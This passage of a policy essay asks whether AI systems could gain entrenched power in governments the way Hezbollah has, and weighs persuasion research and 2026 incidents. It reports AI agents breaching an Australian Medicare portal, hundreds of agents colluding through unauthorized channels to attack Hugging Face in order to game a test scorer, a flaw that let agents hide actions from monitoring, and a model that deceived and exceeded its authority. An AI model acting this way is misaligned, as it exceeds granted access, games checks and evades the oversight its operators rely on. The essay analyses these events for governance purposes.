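The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They scored lower than the AI because it wrote more and replied faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

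The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. This is perhaps the most worrying finding for a government, because an official who receives a long, fluent briefing may be no better at spotting its errors.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

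Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a measurable effect on donations.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters they did not have to decide, while a minister has staff, rival advisers, a party and a career to protect. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so expertise may help a little. But an official might consult the same system every day, and the experiments did not test whether the effect builds over repeated conversations. They also did not test advice that seems neutral, which an official has less reason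 to resist than open argument.

People told the AI what to argue for in every conversation, so the study is evidence about what officials or developers could do with a persuasive system, not about whether an AI would choose to persuade anyone for its own purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every side in a political contest relies on the same few models, the companies that make them can influence the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

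### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against these fears is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so and stayed under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting those products adopted. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and the law requires caution.

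Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Even a very capable system can act only with the access and authority people give it, and institutions can limit both. Organizations already manage unreliable people and machines with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and emergency stops. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI in these ways to become a growing share of human work.

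Albania fits their account well. Its prime minister had a parliamentary majority and wanted AI in procurement quickly, but a year later his officials had barely written the specifications. The British trials also suggest that giving people a tool changes an organization less than one might expect.

The persuasion study fits less well with the prediction in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the fourth experiment, the AI did about three times as well as trained people at persuading participants to give away part of a £1 bonus. That is a small sacrifice, and people may feel it is worth making, so the experiment hardly refutes the prediction.

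They have since clarified their position in a joint essay, published in November 2025 with forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI able to do practically everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future, and that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems for now. So they disagree mainly about how soon such AI will arrive and how quickly organizations will use it, and much less about whether giving it authority would be dangerous.

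Kulveit and colleagues can accept slow adoption, since their argument is about gradual change, but they doubt that institutions will go on wanting people in charge. A ministry that keeps slow human review may lose out to one that drops it, and an army may feel it has no choice if its enemies automate. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that firms and governments also suffer when they automate badly, which gives them a reason to keep control. That answer is convincing for errors that soon become visible, such as a benefits system that pays the wrong people, but less so when people lose influence in a way that does not harm the institution. A government that no longer needs to listen to its citizens may not see their loss of influence as an error.

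Their argument is strongest against the idea that an AI could gain power through its own cleverness, since officials would still have to grant it access. It is weaker against the risk that officials themselves would misuse the AI. Audits and restricted permissions keep an AI system under the control of whoever runs the institution, and a leader would need that control to use the system against his opponents.

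## Where the comparison between an AI and an armed movement holds

Officials can in principle take back the access they give an AI system, just as Lebanese cabinets could have withdrawn their approval of Hezbollah's weapons. No cabinet did so until Israel had badly damaged the movement. Whether an AI system could become as hard to remove depends on what protected Hezbollah and whether the system could get the same protection.

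### The argument in six premises

The cases of Lebanon, Iraq and Sudan suggest six conditions that help an actor inside a state keep its power. If these are the right conditions, an AI system that met all of them could hold power in a government much as Hezbollah has in Lebanon.

| Condition | What Hezbollah had | What an AI system would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Means of coercion the host does not command | An army and rockets under its own leaders | Control of weapons, or of computer systems the state cannot do without |
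| 2. A constituency that would resist its removal | The support of most Lebanese Shia | Users who would defend it against an order to switch it off |
| 3. Supply from outside | Money and weapons from Iran | Computing power and maintenance that the host cannot cut off |
| 4. A host unable or unwilling to refuse | An army that feared splitting by sect, and for years a veto in cabinet | Offices that cannot work without it |
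| 5. An organization that holds together over time | A command that has lasted four decades and outlived its leaders | Aims and coordination that survive restarts, updates and replacement |
| 6. More to gain from unofficial than from official status | Influence over the state without the duty to provide electricity or jobs | Aims that it could pursue better as an adviser than as the responsible authority |

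Nobody has shown that all six conditions are necessary. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces seem to have relied more on gold and pay than on a loyal following, and they still grew strong enough to fight the army. Hezbollah fits the conditions, but that proves little because the list comes largely from its history. Checking an AI system against each condition is more informative.

### Coercion: the Australian portal

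In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps with limited human direction. This one was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards that had been assigned to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

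OpenAI told the agency that runs Australia's Medicare that the agent had read parts of some program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the breach "obviously unacceptable" but said its impact was relatively minor.

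The agent evidently could get past a government's defences, at least on an old and poorly protected system. Hezbollah's weapons, however, influenced cabinets because ministers knew about them and feared what Hezbollah might do. The Australian government did not know about the agent until OpenAI sent an email in September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Secret access like this could be useful for spying or sabotage, but it cannot coerce a government that is unaware of it.

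The agent also made no demands. It went to a government website because its task was about health spending, and a different task would presumably have taken it elsewhere. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon called the breaches accidental. The company has an interest in describing them that way, but Australian officials' published accounts of the agent's conduct are consistent with that description.

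### Organization: the attack on Hugging Face

A few weeks later, another group of OpenAI agents came closer to forming an organization. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

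The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts on to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the group. They recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

The agents' purpose was narrow, though. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would check their work on a test. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

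The attack also died down quickly. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Hezbollah lost its leader, his likely successor and many commanders within weeks in 2024, but still fought another war in 2026.

There was some continuity between agents. Their messages remained after individual runs ended, and a later agent took over work from the one that had set up the main message board. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been creating unauthorized message boards since at least May. So the agents had a recurring tendency to cooperate, which could matter a great deal in more capable systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, warned that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory" (quoted in Defense One,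 2026).

But Wijk and colleagues attribute the attack to the agents' interest in the scorer and a general inclination to help their peers, neither of which is a political aim. Their evidence is limited because they relied on AI systems to read most of the records and found these systems often unreliable. The agreed scope also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

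A long-term task could give an AI system a lasting aim even if it had no political ambitions. If a ministry told an agent to hold down hospital costs for ten years, its goal would last as long as many party programmes, and it might treat a minister's objection as an obstacle, as the Australian agent treated a refused request. Nobody has reported a case like this. OpenAI says, according to Defense One, that the tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. If that figure, which is the company's own, is right, the systems that offices buy behave much better than the ones in these incidents.

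### Constituency: the users who objected

The best evidence on whether people would defend an AI system comes from the Pentagon, which in March 2026 ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) found that many of them disliked the order and thought Anthropic's model, Claude, was better than the alternatives. An IT contractor said career staff thought the order was "stupid". Some people were slow to comply, and others planned to return to Claude once the dispute was over.

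But they mostly obeyed. One official said that "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some staff had gone back to the slower work of searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Claude's users at the Pentagon were far less committed than Hezbollah's supporters, who have fought and died for the movement. Their preference for Claude could delay a decision but was unlikely to overturn it.

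The public may be more attached to AI systems than officials are. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days, but it retired the model from ChatGPT the following February. A government that tried to remove a system that millions relied on for medical or legal advice might face more determined opposition, especially if the system could argue persuasively against its removal.

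### Supply: a patron that can recall the force

An AI system needs computing power and maintenance, which usually come from its developer or a cloud company. The developer therefore resembles a patron, but it has far more control over the AI than Iran has over Hezbollah. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, whereas Hezbollah's fighters would still be there if Iran cut off the group's money.

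OpenAI used this control several times in 2026. It deactivated the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its frontier training in August. OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, this pause covered training and internal use of its most advanced models and ended after 11 days, on 1 October.

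Three days earlier, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due out in October. In tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authority, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

These decisions are good evidence that developers can still withdraw a system, and that at least one will do so to its own disadvantage. But no government depended on any of these models, so OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without closing a hospital or a tax office. If it found the same faults in a model that was running public services, it would have to weigh the danger of leaving the model on against the harm of switching it off.

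A developer also has to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI's security team was reviewing what the company called "billions" of agent runs, and had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

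Developers have less control over open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. After the July attack, Hugging Face's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to investigate, but the tools' safeguards blocked them, so they used a Chinese open-weight model. A state that runs such a model on its own machines need not worry about a foreign company withdrawing it. The state can also switch the model off, a choice Lebanon never had with Hezbollah. But if the officials in charge do not want to switch it off, no developer will do so instead.

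### Refusal: could a state bear the withdrawal?

The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows how hard it can be for a government to give up a system it relies on. In March 2026 Anthropic was the only company with AI models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the armed forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude. Exemptions were possible only for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

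The chief executive of a defence software company told Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The deadline passed in early September. On 11 September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If it kept to that schedule, the change took about seven months. Anthropic also lost its court challenge to the Pentagon's supply chain risk label (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

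So the world's best-funded military could do without its main model, given half a year and several other American suppliers. But it had chosen to leave, and it kept using the model while it prepared. It could hardly have coped as well if the developer had withdrawn the model overnight in the middle of a war. For a smaller country, the effect of a withdrawal would depend on what the system did. Albania would lose a useful assistant on a government website if the technology behind Diella disappeared today. If Diella were already assessing every public tender, officials would have to stop procurement or do the work by hand, which would be possible only if they still had people who knew how.

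This condition depends more on the host than on the AI system. Two governments could buy the same model, and only one might be unable to give it up, because it had dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Cambanis and Mansour similarly argue that a lack of accountability in the state allows armed groups to operate both inside and outside it.

### Who gains from unofficial status

An AI system can benefit from staying unofficial only if it has aims that holding office would get in the way of, and the incidents of 2026 do not show that any system has such aims. Systems also don't choose their own status. Diella, for example, cannot legally hold office, whatever its title.

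Ministers and developers could both gain from this arrangement. A minister could let software make an unpopular decision and then blame the software. A developer could influence policy through its model's advice without facing voters. Australia's response to the Medicare breach suggests that developers will not always escape responsibility. Kwon flew to Sydney, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry and said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Hezbollah's leaders have never had to explain a war to a Lebanese parliamentary committee. However, the apology did OpenAI little harm, and the government was still considering whether the company had broken the law.

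The argument therefore fails for the AI systems known in 2026. More capable models might change the result on coercion and organization, and developers would probably notice some of that change in testing. Constituency and dependence could grow even if the models did not improve, if more offices used them and fewer people remembered how to work without them.

### Three rival comparisons

A permanent civil service is a better comparison than Hezbollah for the power of advice. Max Weber thought that a politician facing trained officials was like an amateur facing experts. Officials stay when ministers leave, draft the laws, and decide which options a minister sees. An AI system that wrote briefings could become influential in the same way, without weapons or a patron. The comparison also suggests familiar safeguards, such as keeping records of advice and consulting rival advisers. But a civil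 service is made up of many people who disagree with one another and can leak, resign or refuse an unlawful order. If ten ministries use the same model, they may all get the same bad advice.

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon in their dispute is closest to that of a defence contractor. Governments have long depended on companies that make complicated equipment and know how to maintain it. Changing suppliers is slow because other systems are built around the product. Palantir's Maven, which the Pentagon uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, had workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Contract law and competition policy offer remedies for this kind of dependence, but they are less useful when a product does things that neither its maker nor its buyer wanted. Unlike a faulty aircraft, an AI could break into a foreign government's website to complete its task.

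The East India Company shows how a private supplier can end up governing. The English Crown chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. It built its own army, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom it had recently defeated, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. For years it ruled there formally under his authority, much as a hybrid actor would. The emperor could not take the grant back, but Britain's parliament could, because the company also needed a charter from London, which from 1793 came up for renewal every twenty years. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and all its commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over its territories and army in 1858, after a major rebellion in India.

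AI developers have no armies or territory, so a strong state can control them much more easily than an armed movement. The comparison is more worrying for countries that buy AI from abroad. The American government can regulate an American AI company or cancel its contracts, just as the British parliament could rewrite the East India Company's charter. A small country that depends on the same company has much less influence over it, although unlike the Mughal emperor, it was not forced into the arrangement.

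Of the three comparisons, the one with a contractor explains most of what happened between AI companies and governments in 2026. Hezbollah's history is more useful on the narrower question of how a state can keep approving an exception after the original reason for it has weakened, until withdrawing approval no longer ends the exception.

### Should AI count as a new kind of actor?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that comparisons like these hold back AI policy, and that lawmakers have fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure. Each label brings its own laws, and these conflict. Product safety law concentrates on the moment a system enters the market, when its designers have already made the most important choices. The paper proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor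 in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among the four that borrow from the separation of powers and federalism. It claims that AI systems already do things we normally associate with institutions, not that they are persons or conscious.

The criticism is fair insofar as a single comparison can hide what does not fit it. But the paper mainly discusses comparisons with other technologies, and an armed movement is not a technology. It also concedes that analogy is a normal way for institutions to learn, and its own proposal relies on an analogy, extending ideas about states and companies to software. A comparison is less misleading when the writer states what would have to be true for it to hold. The comparison with Hezbollah largely fails on supply, for instance, because a developer can switch its AI system off.

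Calling AI an actor "in its own right" could also help companies avoid responsibility. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' examples include systems that screen job applicants or decide on loans, but in those cases a company chose the system, profits from it and can turn it off. After the Medicare breach, Australian politicians had someone to question because everyone treated the agent as OpenAI's responsibility. A law that recognized the agent as a separate actor might have given the company an excuse. The proposal would make more sense if a system kept operating after its developer and its users had both tried to stop it.

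### Does the comparison assume hostility?

Another objection is that comparing AI to a movement many governments call terrorist assumes that AI is an enemy. Companies build AI systems to be helpful, and most of the work these systems do in government offices is routine. The comparison could also lead people to mistake an ordinary failure for a plot, or lead governments to respond with secrecy and bans when better procurement rules would be enough.

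Most of the six conditions do not require hostility. A ministry can become unable to function without a system that has only ever been helpful, and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without a hostile AI. Hezbollah was not simply hostile to the Lebanese state either. It fought beside the army at Arsal, and its clinics treated people the state had neglected. Many Lebanese accepted its special status because it did things they valued, which made that status harder to end.

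The objection is stronger against the conditions on coercion and unofficial status, which make little sense for a system that wants nothing. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that the worry about overreaction is reasonable. According to Croxton's article, officials normally apply the supply chain risk label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic, an American company, after a disagreement over terms of use.

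### What a host state can learn

Lebanon suffered badly from an exception with no end date. Its cabinets endorsed Hezbollah's weapons without specifying when the endorsement would lapse, so any government that wanted to end it had to start a confrontation. Britain's parliament had an easier task with the East India Company, because each charter expired unless parliament renewed it. Governments could also set expiry dates on permissions for AI systems, particularly those that make decisions about people or have access to sensitive data. Under the Pentagon's memo, only one named official could grant an exemption, and only with a plan for managing the risk. An expiry date would strengthen such a rule. Deadlines can be dangerous when the other side has an army, as Sudan found, but they are easier to set for AI now because no system in government use today can fight over one.

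Clear responsibility would have helped Australia. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach about a month after recording it, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Information Age reports that the agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness after five days and took the portal offline. It also reports that the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on the ninth day. These delays did not require bad intentions. A government could require developers to report such incidents to one office within a fixed time, and give that office the power to suspend a system immediately. Australia is considering mandatory reporting and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

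A government also needs to be able to do without its AI provider. It could keep a second supplier, store its data in formats that other systems can read, and retain enough staff to do essential work by hand. It could test these arrangements by switching a system off for a day to see what stops. They cost money and reduce the savings that made AI attractive, so a poor country may reasonably limit them to services such as benefits, courts and elections. Lebanon had no comparable backup for Hezbollah. Its cabinet could ban the group's military activities within hours in March 2026, but the country had no army that most people trusted to defend the south without Hezbollah.

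Independence from suppliers also carries a risk. If a government runs its own model or can easily replace a supplier that objects, a refusal like Anthropic's cannot stop officials from using the system against the public. Courts and auditors would need the power to stop them.
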